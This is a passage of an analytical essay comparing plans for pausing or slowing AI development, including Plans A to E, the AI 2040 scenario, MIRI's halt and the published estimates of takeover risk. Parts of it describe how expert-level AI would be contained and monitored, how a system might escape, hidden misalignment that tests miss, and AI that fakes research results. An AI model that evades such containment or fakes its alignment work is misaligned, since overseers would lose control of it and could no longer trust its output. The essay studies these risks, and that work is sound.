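A company that pauses alone cannot control what its rivals do afterwards, but it can still benefit from stopping for a few weeks to repair a known weakness, since it loses little of its lead and creates almost no overhang. A year-long pause by the most cautious company is much harder to justify without a solution, unless its rivals depend heavily on copying it. When the leading countries stop together, a year or two is long enough to build inspection systems and, at least in Gan's example, short enough for those systems to keep detecting cheating in time. A pause of ten years or more carries a different risk,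 because if it collapses, many more people will be able to build what it was meant to prevent.

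## What do published plans assume that time will buy?

Anyone who proposes a delay has to decide what should happen when it ends. Several published plans address this, and their proposed delays range from almost none to an indefinite halt.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, ranks plans by how much political will they need. In Plan A, strong international cooperation secures ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C uses two to nine months of one company's lead, and Plan D relies on a small safety team inside a company that makes little effort on safety. In Plan E, almost nobody tries to reduce the risk. In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that follows a Plan A year by year. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research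 Institute (MIRI) propose the longest delay, an international halt to work on superintelligence until people can build it safely.

### When the company hardly waits

*The current bottleneck is political will* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. They have a small share of the company's computing power and cannot stop it from training stronger models. They try to get as much safety research as possible out of the company's AI systems and prepare for a handoff that has some chance of being safe.

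Plan D has no exit condition because it has no real delay. The company builds its next model when it wants to, so the team's work helps only if it makes that model or its monitoring somewhat better. Plan E has no such team, so the best use of the time is to persuade people that they need one.

A company might also be willing to wait, but only briefly. *What's the short timeline plan?* describes a hypothetical developer that expects to build AGI (AI that can do most work as well as people) by 2027. The developer will carry out any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. The post offers some suggestions, but its writer thinks they are nowhere near sufficient and asks others for better ones.

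Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Greenblatt's co-authors, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that three months is far too short, even with expert-level AI systems helping. Tests may miss hidden misalignment (see section 3), and developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps to retrain a model with a different design. Four stops of three months each would take a year.

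He adds that safety takes ongoing resources, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. A safe training method may need more computing power, so training takes longer. Someone who accepts this can still want the three months, but should not expect to find a solution in that time.

### Spending a company's lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a draft roadmap for Plan C, which the AI Futures Project published with its scenario. They call it very rough and compare it to internal research notes. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and will give up several months of that lead for safety, but is still inclined to push on and accept a large risk to win.

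Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* also advises against using up a lead too early, in its case for an imaginary developer called Magma. Until AI makes AI software research more than about three times faster, it recommends that Magma increase its models' capabilities aggressively and devote most of its safety resources to raising awareness of the risks, preparing to get safety research out of AI systems, and building extreme security.

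Past that point, Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI systems to be capable enough to scheme dangerously and very useful for safety research. In their plan, the company keeps going until its models could do all of its AI research and ongoing safety work if they were aligned. Then it stops and uses most of its lead. This is the argument for late delay from section 6. They would not normally wait for still better AI, because the company would have to slow the research to a pace at which people could check it.

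Greenblatt and Larsen would end the pause when the models are ready for a handoff, meaning they are aligned, wise and competent enough that each system they build improves on the last in all three respects. They would also keep part of the lead in reserve so that the AI systems have time to proceed carefully after they take over. A company with a six-month lead might pause for four months and keep two in reserve. With the multiplier of 3.6 from section 6, those four months would produce about 14 months of ordinary research.

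Plan C includes this test for ending the pause, but in practice the timing depends on rivals, because a company's lead can run out before its models pass. Greenblatt and Larsen don't claim to have a good answer for that case. They accept going ahead at substantial risk, because a less careful rival might otherwise build a more dangerous system first. They say takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

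The draft describes a few options for a company that doesn't trust its models. It could stop increasing their capabilities, let rivals overtake it and put everything into safety methods that the winner might adopt. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would do this, although they think it may look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight. The company could also try to run detailed copies of human brains on computers, so that people rather than AI could work at machine speed. They guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years after powerful AI arrives, with a huge budget. A 12-month lead would cover at most a third of that time.

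A more promising fallback is to use the AI systems to buy more time. They could design technology for verifying treaties, search for secret AI projects, or demonstrate dangers that make governments more willing to act. People can check much of this work by having one team try to break what another has built. A company that used its lead this way could fail to align any AI system and still give governments the tools for a much longer delay, but governments would have to use them in time.

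The draft recommends slowing down early in one situation, when China is advancing mostly by stealing or copying American models and US companies coordinate with one another. An early slowdown then has almost no downside because China slows down too, and the companies could match the pace China would keep on its own. Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to manage even the basic plan. They predict that developers will increase capabilities too quickly and end up in a handoff they never decided on.

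### One to three years from Washington

Plan B allows more time for the same kind of work, with the US government protecting the American lead. In the version that accompanies *AI 2040*, the government also tries to slow Chinese AI, possibly through sabotage. The extra time ends when China catches up or the conflict escalates out of control, regardless of progress on alignment.

Talks have usually failed by then. According to Kokotajlo, in the short scenarios for Plans B and C, China rejects a deal because the United States won't let it verify American compliance. A government that chooses Plan B for its speed therefore still needs the verification tools a treaty requires, in case it later wants a longer delay.

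### A decade secured by treaty

In the main scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030. A series of alarming incidents persuades a US president that nobody controls the situation, and the president offers China a joint system of regulation, which China accepts. *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that the two governments start with a crude, rushed stopgap deal and build a more robust system from there.

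In Astral Codex Ten's account of the main steps, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

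Progress then continues under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. Larsen told Axios that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", compared with one year on the present course. Companies in several countries train models below the ceiling and publish their methods, so that outside researchers can find faults and no company gets far ahead. In the mid-2030s the companies build AI systems about as good as the best human experts, and both governments stop raising the ceiling.

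They stop there because such systems are capable enough to do nearly all research and, the planners hope, still weak enough to contain. The safety case rests on containment, so it doesn't require the systems to be aligned. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from rival companies and countries watch every action. Teams of people, and teams of AI systems acting as if they were misaligned, keep attacking the defences. If a system escaped anyway, the authorities would be prepared to bargain with it.

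Researchers would first use these systems to produce AI that does alignment work without faking results. They would then run billions of copies, which Astral Codex Ten estimates would provide tens of billions of researcher-years. The best outcome would be a new kind of AI, mathematically simple enough for people to prove that it is aligned or at least accepts correction.

The plan has two exit conditions. The first is met around 2040, when people are very certain that their AI systems are fully aligned. They then give the systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The second condition, for building superintelligence, is stricter and requires an alignment method proven to work on superintelligence itself. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover, but Scott Alexander says this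 is only for the sake of the story. He would give the aligned systems until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

### How much research the time contains

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in a decade. He finds it plausible that they could solve it in a few years with a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast. But as in section 6, some of the work may be impossible to speed up. The table uses the formula from that section and assumes that AI speeds up the rest of the work tenfold in Plans B and C and a hundredfold in *AI 2040*.

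| Plan | Calendar time | Research done if AI can speed up 80% of it | Research done if AI can speed up half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C, shortest lead | 2 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Plan C, longest lead | 9 months | 32 months | 16 months |
| Plan B, longest lead | 3 years | 11 years | 5 years |
| *AI 2040*, from 2035 to 2040 | 5 years | 24 years | 10 years |

If AI can speed up only half of alignment research, the five years with expert-level AI would produce about as much progress as ten years of human work, which is probably too little by Kokotajlo's own estimate. Running more copies of the AI would barely help, because the other half of the research would still go at human speed. The years before 2035 would add some progress, but the AI systems of that period would be weaker.

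In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors agreed that making AI good at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The author mainly replied that Plan A would give people a chance to learn which of AI's arguments to trust, because they would live with roughly human-level AI for many years and many of them would have access to it. A nine-month lead wouldn't give them that chance.

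The choice between these plans depends heavily on how difficult one believes the problem is (section 2). Someone who expects a solution to take about 3 years of research would give the longest Plan C lead a 43% chance of producing one, using the 80% column. Someone who expects about 30 years would give that lead almost no chance and the last row 37%, or 6% if AI can speed up only half of the work. These figures understate Plan C's prospects, because before the handoff it needs only AI systems that people are right to trust, not a full solution. Still, they suggest why someone who expects 30 years of research would not accept a plan that buys only months.

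### What is left if the decade fails

80,000 Hours reports that Plan A lets the pause at expert level continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But Alexander warns that such agreements tend to break down, so the pause could end before alignment is solved.

As a safeguard, the planners propose a rule that makes progress reversible. Kokotajlo worries that by the time a deal collapsed, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it was signed. By Gan's formulas, the 18 months of full-speed development in his scenario would shrink to about eight months with ten times the computing power and less than three with a hundred times.

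To prevent this, each government would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Each could hold a remote kill switch, or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, so that neither would have to attack the other's own territory. If both sides destroyed the new data centres, they would return to roughly the computing power they had at the start. Kokotajlo expects difficult bargaining over who may destroy what, and concedes that the talks might fail on this point. Mongolia and Canada would also gain power over the data centres, since they could destroy them too.

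The scheme can destroy machines, but it can't erase published research on training expert-level AI, and the plan requires researchers to publish almost all such research. This may be why the scenario is designed to hold back new algorithms and get most progress from additional chips. That makes progress easier to reverse, as long as the limits on algorithms hold.

One person at Lightcone, whose staff helped to produce the scenario, would do the opposite and have governments tightly restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve slowly. This person thinks that would buy 15 to 30 years by itself in many cases. If such a deal collapsed, there would be no stockpile of chips to destroy, and companies would need a long time to build one.

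Kokotajlo is sympathetic, but thinks most of the misalignment risk comes from new kinds of AI and comparatively little from larger versions of familiar ones. Plentiful computing power could also make safety methods practical. If a method for keeping AI readable needs ten times as much computing power, companies could adopt it after a year or two of growth in supply. Without that growth, it would make them ten times slower.

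### What happened when people played it out

The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average than the others, but some still ended badly.

In one game, the two governments strictly limited the computing power used to develop AI, without making the research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do alignment research. After a couple of years the players had learned little. A new administration then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo says this sort of thing happened roughly twice.

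In these games a pause bought time, produced no solution and ended in catastrophe. The players lost partly because the limits they designed to slow dangerous research also stopped most safety research. These results aren't evidence of how hard alignment is, because in such exercises the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned. They are better evidence of how informed people expect a new government to treat an agreement that has achieved little.

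A real Plan A would face that test more than once. If the countries signed in 2029 and the handoff came in 2040, Americans would vote for a president in 2032 and 2036. If each election had a one in five chance of bringing in a government that abandons the deal, the deal would have a 64% chance of surviving both.

In another Plan A game, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The scenario's appendix on failures also consists largely of human mistakes. Monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials who want the project to succeed underestimate the risks in a safety case. In one version, a leader decides to push ahead and dares everyone else to stop him. A clear exit condition wouldn't prevent any of this if the people applying it want to exit.

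### Whether the deal is one that both sides would sign

Alexander openly says that the scenario has America make only good decisions, while other countries behave as they plausibly would. He thinks China would accept an enforced tie because it shares many American fears and is losing the race. But the United States might refuse, because a tie would mean giving up its lead. The planners worked hard on China's reasons to sign, but they assumed that the United States would be willing.

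The United States and China would also find it hard to agree on numbers. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, looks at the limits on computing power and robots that would keep either country's economy from outgrowing the other's. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. The reviewer can't find a natural way to divide such quotas and calls this the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, presumably in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country has when it signs.

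A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the scenario oversimplifies American politics. It requires the country's leaders to accept by about 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from rivalry with China, though most politicians treat the two as unrelated. The commenter asks why leaders who accepted this would leave something so dangerous to private companies. A government takeover would be a simpler campaign promise, and US law might allow it. But a takeover would end the independence of the companies that publish their research and compete under the ceiling, and the plan relies on those companies to keep power dispersed.

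A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that much of *AI 2040* was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. Kokotajlo answers such doubts by saying that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the world. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to his own belief that Plan A will be easier to achieve than a complete shutdown.

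Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, points to the team's strong forecasting record. Greenblatt placed second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest on AI forecasts, and Kokotajlo's older predictions about 2026 have held up very well. Zvi adds that past performance guarantees nothing. The record also mostly concerns what AI companies would do if left alone, so it is weaker evidence about whether two rival governments would keep an unprecedented treaty for a decade.

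Kokotajlo has already changed one part of the plan, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones, some of the delay would begin before any treaty, and a failed negotiation would be less of a setback.

### A halt without an end date

MIRI's researchers propose an agreement that would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until it can be done safely. They think humanity could probably survive the other dangers of AI, but not a takeover, and they consider a halt the only acceptable way to prevent one. The halt would last until the safety problem is fully solved, and partial progress would not justify ending it early.

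People could use a long halt for theoretical work on alignment, which needs little computing power. The more ambitious proposal is to enhance human intelligence (see section 2) using genetics or devices connected to the brain. Under this plan, people would wait for better human researchers, rather than for AI systems that they can trust to do the research, as in Plan C and *AI 2040*.

If the halt collapses first, very little of the safety that MIRI wanted remains, though any enhanced people would still be there. MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher also look beyond a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which examines four possible futures and how each could end well. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* praises it as the broadest plan so far for this reason.

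### Controlled progress or a shutdown

The scenario includes a shutdown as one option, called Plan S. In a discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he expects a shutdown to break down eventually, after which AI development would resume at full speed. He would reconsider if a shutdown turned out to be politically easier and more stable.

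He also fears secret projects. Under Plan A, governments can adjust the speed of the open projects to stay ahead of a hidden one, but not too far ahead, because the hidden project probably steals from them. Under a shutdown, only the hidden project advances. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would be only 0.002% of the computing power that the United States may own in 2032 under Plan A, but it could be decisive in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.

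Another reason Kokotajlo gives against a shutdown is that people would give up most of the benefits of human-level AI. One commenter thought that the regulated projects were themselves the danger, and that rules letting the big companies continue would hardly reduce the chance of extinction. Plan A also requires companies to publish their ideas, which could include a learning algorithm efficient enough for modest hardware. The commenter would restrict the exchange of research and, if that became possible, close the laboratories and ban the funding and training of AI researchers. People could keep using existing models.

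The scenario's team replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. The commenter agreed that this would be very bad, but still preferred it to publication. On this view, extra time has value even without a plan for using it, because any delay leaves more time for a rescue that nobody can now foresee.

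The participants also disagreed about human enhancement. The scenario's main text and its Plan S leave it out, and the person who wrote the short scenarios considers it only one of several ways the world could be better prepared after a few decades. Reliable lie detectors, monitoring that protects privacy, or a rule that developers must prove in advance that their systems are safe might help as much. Enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence faster than anyone else could.

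A commenter replied that enhancement was much more powerful than the other items on that list. The commenter argued that if everyone were three standard deviations less intelligent, nobody would be aware of the danger, and that an equal increase might reveal options people can't imagine now. The commenter also suspected that humanity could be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

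According to the short scenarios, raising the whole world's intelligence by that much is almost impossible within 30 years, and very unlikely within 60 even if a ban on AI lasted for a century. Enhancing a small group would be quicker, but if the method worked on embryos, a halt that relied on them would have to last at least two decades while they grew up.

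## How much risk reduction do the plans' own estimates attach to time?

Eli Lifland gives numerical estimates for the plans from the last section in "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*. Hamamoto (2026) reports his figures in *What Is AI 2040?*. Lifland assumes that someone attempts each plan starting in early 2029 and gives his median estimate across the ways of carrying it out. He is "very much not confident" in the exact values but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D.

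| Plan | Takeoff length | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| B: sabotage of Chinese AI | 2 years (cyber) or 3 years (physical attacks) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
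| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |

The last column gives the range of answers from five of the scenario's authors, and the other figures are Lifland's. Plan C+ is a variant in which the US government slows American companies by at least two months and does not sabotage China. In Plan D, companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and anything less counts as Plan E.

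### Takeoff length and time bought

Takeoff length in this table is the time from the automated coder, an AI that can take over the programming in AI research, to the first AI capable of a takeover. A change in takeoff length can be larger or smaller than the time bought. If the pause in training that opens Plan A delays the automated coder and everything after it by a year, people gain a year but the takeoff stays the same length. If the automated coder arrived a year early and the first AI capable of a takeover arrived on schedule, the takeoff would be a year longer but nobody would have gained any time.

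In the scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040, but Lifland's takeoff for Plan A is only five years longer than for Plan D. One likely reason is that he measures takeoff only until AI is capable of a takeover, which should come before superintelligence.

The difference in takeoff length between two plans is therefore a rough proxy for time bought. But it does cover the months when AI can do much of the research, and section 6 gave reasons to think those months are worth more than earlier ones.

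### What each added month is worth

Dividing each gain in safety by the extra months of takeoff gives very uneven results. The table uses the three-year version of Plan B.

| Step | Added takeoff | Added chance of avoiding takeover | Points per added month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D to Plan C | 1.2 months | 15 points | 12.5 |
| Plan C to Plan C+ | 4.8 months | 5 points | 1.0 |
| Plan C+ to Plan B | 18 months | 5 points | 0.3 |
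| Plan B to Plan A | 36 months | 22 points | 0.6 |

The first step adds about five weeks and accounts for almost a third of the total gain. After that a month is worth far less, although its value rises again in the last step because of the choice of the three-year version. With the two-year version, which relies on cyberattacks, the last two steps are worth 0.8 and 0.5 points a month, and the value of a month falls at every step.

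Hamamoto gives the same 50% for both versions of Plan B, so physical attacks on China's projects lengthen takeoff by a year but apparently add no safety. An escalating conflict might leave too little attention for safety research to benefit from the extra year, but rounding could also hide a small gain. Plan B's estimated chance of a great future is no higher than C+'s. According to the scenario, Plan B could also bring war and concentrate power, neither of which counts as a takeover by AI.

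People often expect each doubling of the time to bring the same gain, for the reasons given in Section 2. A logarithmic curve through Plans D and A gives about 18 points per doubling of the takeoff time, but it doesn't fit Lifland's figures for the plans in between well. A curve through Plans C and A gives 13 points per doubling and fits most of those figures much better.

| Plan | Lifland's estimate | Curve through D and A | Curve through C and A |
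|---|---|---|---|
| D (1 year) | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| C (1.1 years) | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| C+ (1.5 years) | 45% | 36% | 46% |
| B, cyber (2 years) | 50% | 43% | 51% |
| B, physical attacks (3 years) | 50% | 54% | 59% |
| A (6 years) | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Every plan that includes any slowdown, except physical sabotage, lies within about a point of the second curve. Only the race is far from it, at 13 points below. On this reading, the extra five weeks in Plan C account for about 2 of its 15 points, and something else about the plan accounts for the other 13.

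Lifland probably didn't calculate his estimates from a curve, and a curve through two of six points will often pass near a third. But we would expect this pattern if time has diminishing returns and racing companies waste most of the time they have.

### What comes with the first month

A company that gives up part of its lead would probably also move staff and computing power to safety, listen to its safety team and hold back models that worry it. The 15-point rise in the chance of avoiding takeover comes from all these changes together, and the month of delay is only the easiest part to measure. If a law made a company wait a month but the company otherwise kept racing, 2 points would be a better guess.

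The plans differ far more in resources than in length. Hamamoto reports that Plan D provides 200 safety-researcher-years and 500,000 H100-years of computing power for safety, while Plan A provides a million researcher-years and 100 billion H100-years. An H100-year is a year's work by one H100 chip. Plan A's takeoff is six times as long as Plan D's, but it has 5,000 times as much safety research labour and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. Six years of racing with Plan D's staff would provide only 1,200 researcher-years.

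Twelve doublings of researchers' labour separate Plan D from Plan A, and time alone accounts for fewer than three of them. If every doubling counted equally, each would add just under 4 points of risk reduction. This calculation ignores work that more people can't speed up, such as observing a system over months, so it probably understates how much the time contributes.

Some policies could change how companies use their time without much delay. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that American companies might have to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to transparent safety work, compared with the 1% that is enough to qualify as Plan D. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading laboratories use about half their computing power for AI research and development. He wanted to cut that to about 10%, which would slow the race and free chips for safety research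 and customers.

Lifland's estimates in section 1 for Amodei's waiting period range from about two to five months. At 13 points per doubling, lengthening a one-year takeoff by that much would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by about 3 to 7 points on the second curve. This is only a rough indication, because those delays end at different milestones from Lifland's takeoff.

### Greenblatt's estimates

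Greenblatt made a similar comparison in October 2025 and was more optimistic. He put the takeover risk at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, his figure for Plan D was about 45%. Plan D involves no real delay, so about 30 of the 68 percentage points between his worst and best plans come from having a small safety team.

By July 2026 he had raised his estimate of Plan A's takeover risk to about 19%, while his estimate for Plan D was still about 45%. The gain from moving from Plan D to Plan A had therefore shrunk from 38 percentage points to 26 in nine months. *The current bottleneck* comments that the larger reduction requires a near-ideal Plan A.

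The scenario's authors disagree more about Plan D than about Plan A. The table shows takeover risk, and its Plan C column refers to events as they unfold in the scenario.

| Author | Plan D | Plan C | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 45% | 20% | 19% |
| Lifland | 75% | 50% | 28% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 70% | 19–30% |

Larsen and Kokotajlo both put the risk under Plan C at about 70%, so it is hard to guess how Larsen and Greenblatt agreed to call takeover arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

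Kokotajlo estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan C removes 20 percentage points of risk, and that the much longer move from Plan C to Plan A removes at least another 40. Greenblatt estimates that the first move removes 25 points and the second almost none. Their estimates aren't perfectly comparable, since the risk under Plan C depends on the version. Lifland puts it at 50% for the scenario's version and 60% for a typical one. Even if Greenblatt's figure for Plan C were 10 points higher, the first move would still reduce risk more than the second.

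The repeated halvings in section 2 produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks a race has a 90% chance of ending in takeover needs a great deal of time before the odds look good, while someone who puts the chance at about 50% can get most of the benefit from a few months of care. So people disagree about how much time to ask for partly because they disagree about how dangerous the race is, and nobody has good data on that.

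All six people who made these estimates worked on the same scenario, so their estimates are not independent. The starting date is also a problem. Kokotajlo told the senators that he sees about a 50% chance that the whole AI research process will be automated by the end of 2028. By that estimate, a plan that begins in early 2029 has about a 50% chance of starting after AI research is fully automated.

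### A likely short delay or an unlikely long one

All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely to happen. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. They give Plan A between 3% and 15%.

These odds make the best plan look less important than it does in Lifland's first table. If Plan A has a 3% to 15% chance of happening and then a 42% chance of leading to a great future, it contributes 1 to 6 percentage points to the overall chance of a great future. Plan D has only a 10% chance of leading to a great future, but it is so much more likely to happen that it contributes 2.5 to 5 points.

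Suppose an advocate can move one point of probability away from Plan D. On Lifland's figures, moving it to Plan C raises the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 0.15 points, and moving it to Plan A raises that chance by 0.47 points. Plan C is therefore the better target only if moving probability there is about three times as easy as moving it to Plan A. On Kokotajlo's figures, it would have to be three to three and a half times as easy. Greenblatt's current figures for Plans C and A are nearly equal, so any advantage in ease is enough to favor Plan C.

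This comparison assumes that the same effort raises any plan's probability by the same number of points. Effort might instead multiply a plan's probability, for example by doubling the number of officials who favour it. On Lifland's figures, doubling Plan C's probability from a starting point between 10% and 20%, at the expense of Plan D, would reduce risk by 1.5 to 3 points. Doubling Plan A's probability would reduce it by 1.4 to 7 points. An author who gives Plan A a 3% chance would find promoting either plan about equally good, and one who gives it 15% would strongly prefer promoting Plan A.

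Improving a plan can also reduce risk, even if the plan becomes no more likely. If better methods raised the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D from 25% to 30%, the overall chance would rise by 1.25 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on how likely Plan D is. Getting the same benefit from Plan A would require shifting about 3 to 5 percentage points of probability to it from other plans. For someone who gives Plan A a 3% chance, that would at least double its probability.

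In October 2025, Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of company staff and leaders. That is reasonable if the odds of the other plans are hard to change. At the time, he thought Plan A would cut the risk to 7%. His newer estimate of 19% strengthens the case for focusing on Plans C and D.

*The current bottleneck* objects that this way of ranking plans treats political will as fixed, when people could work to increase it. Its writer runs a think tank that tries to do so and admits the conflict of interest. By the writer's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, and that number has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. If it kept doubling at that rate, half of Congress would have discussed the subject by late 2027, in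 time for a deal in 2029. The writer doesn't consider the trend solid, though, and a member who mentions the danger has not necessarily agreed to a treaty.

The essay argues well that advocacy for Plan A is neglected. It cites an estimate that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and suggests the ratio should be closer to one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. If few people have tried to persuade officials, the first serious attempts may accomplish more than Plan A's low odds imply. But those odds already include some guess about future advocacy, so raising them to allow for it would count some of it twice.

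### Asking for a little

The comparison of Plans C and A leaves out the effect that a campaign for one could have on the odds of the other. Someone who believes, as Wei Dai does, that several decades may be necessary has reason to fear that modest requests will make a long pause harder to get. Companies that have waited three months could say they have done what the critics wanted, and politicians might consider the matter closed.

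On Lifland's figures, even a small effect of this kind matters. A campaign that moves three points from Plan D to Plan C gains 0.45 points, but if it also moves one point from Plan A back to Plan D, it loses 0.47 points, which cancels the gain.

By contrast, Kokotajlo's idea of regulating American companies first, described in section 8, treats a modest step as a route to an international deal. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C+ reduces risk by 0.20 points if the regulation goes no further. If one in four such futures went on to become Plan A, and did as well as a Plan A that started earlier, the reduction would be 0.27 points. Domestic rules would then be worth more per point than Plan C, but still less than going straight to an international deal.

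Section 6 described a similar dispute over early and late pauses, with no clear evidence either way. Events in 2026 slightly favor the stepping-stone view, since companies that paused in the summer asked for a general slowdown in the autumn. But the incidents that led to the pauses could also have led to those requests.

### What the 72% assumes about broken deals

Plan A may not last as long as it needs to. Lifland guesses, with high uncertainty, that an international slowdown deal has a 35% to 40% chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years. If his 72% already accounts for that risk, it also implies an estimate of how people would fare after a deal ended early. The table uses 37.5%, the middle of his range.

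| Chance of avoiding takeover if the deal holds | Implied chance if it breaks down |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 80% | 59% |

Lifland's estimates imply that a broken deal would leave people with a 25% chance of avoiding takeover, the same as a race, even if a deal that held were certain to prevent it. If a deal that held had a 90% chance of preventing takeover, a broken one would do about as well as Plan C. So by his numbers, several years of Plan A are worth having even if the deal collapses before anyone solves alignment. His reason is that a deal that dissolved after three years would already have produced much useful alignment research, done with AI systems better than today's. He thinks a full halt would produce less, because researchers would have worked with weaker systems.

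Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises an objection that bears on the second column. Plan A holds software progress back at the edge of an intelligence explosion while building up a lot of hardware. If people lost control of the process, the explosion could be ten times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year under Plan D would then last about five weeks, leaving less time to react than if there had never been a deal. The mutual threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this, so the objection matters most if that threat fails.

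In the worst case, every broken deal would end in takeover. With a 90% chance of avoiding takeover when the deal holds, Plan A would still avoid it 56% of the time overall, more often than Plan B. But the scenario needs ten years, and the 37.5% chance of breakdown covers only the first five. If that risk stayed the same for the second five years, about 61% of deals would fail before the end. In the worst case, Plan A would then avoid takeover only 35% of the time, less often than Plan C, which adds about five weeks.

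## How long is it worth waiting when waiting has costs?

Lifland's estimates cover the risk that a delay removes, but not what people lose while they wait. The most obvious loss is lives. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and an aligned superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of these deaths. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If Anthropic's six-week postponement delayed life-saving medicine by two to three days, which is Lifland's estimate for dangerous capabilities, it could lead to at most 340,000 to 510,000 additional deaths. The real figure is probably much lower, because AI might not prevent all these deaths and might not be aligned.

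People who wait also remain exposed for longer to other dangers that a superintelligence might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Meanwhile, they go without other benefits it could provide, such as better health and greater wealth.

### Weighing AI against other extinction risks

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of when to launch a superintelligence. Until the launch, humanity faces a constant yearly chance, b, of dying out from other causes. The launch either makes humanity safe for good or destroys it. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals b.

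If a year of work raises the chance that the AI is aligned from 50% to 55%, that chance has grown by a tenth, so waiting is worthwhile unless other causes have at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity that year. If the risk of launching falls at a steady rate λ and other causes pose a background risk of b a year, people should launch once the launch risk reaches b / (b + λ). At λ = 0.1, the launch risk falls by 9.5% a year. If it starts at 50% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait 39 years, until the launch risk is about 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should wait 17 years and accept a launch risk of 9%.

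A constant background risk will destroy humanity eventually, so it is always right to launch the AI at some point, however dangerous it still is. That point comes sooner if the background risk grows. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every decade as biological weapons become easier to make, the best wait falls from 39 years to 23, and people should accept a launch risk of about 5%.

Governments may also care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk fell to 9%, though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. Suppose the technique cuts the risk from 15% to 8%. The government would then launch immediately instead of waiting five years and launching at 9%. Launching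 at 8% is slightly safer, so the technique does harm only if those five years would have produced something better, such as a treaty that stopped the government from launching.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Binder's model counts only the survival of humanity, so ordinary deaths don't affect the answer. They are central to a paper Bostrom circulated in February 2026. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means that only the interests of people who already exist count. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

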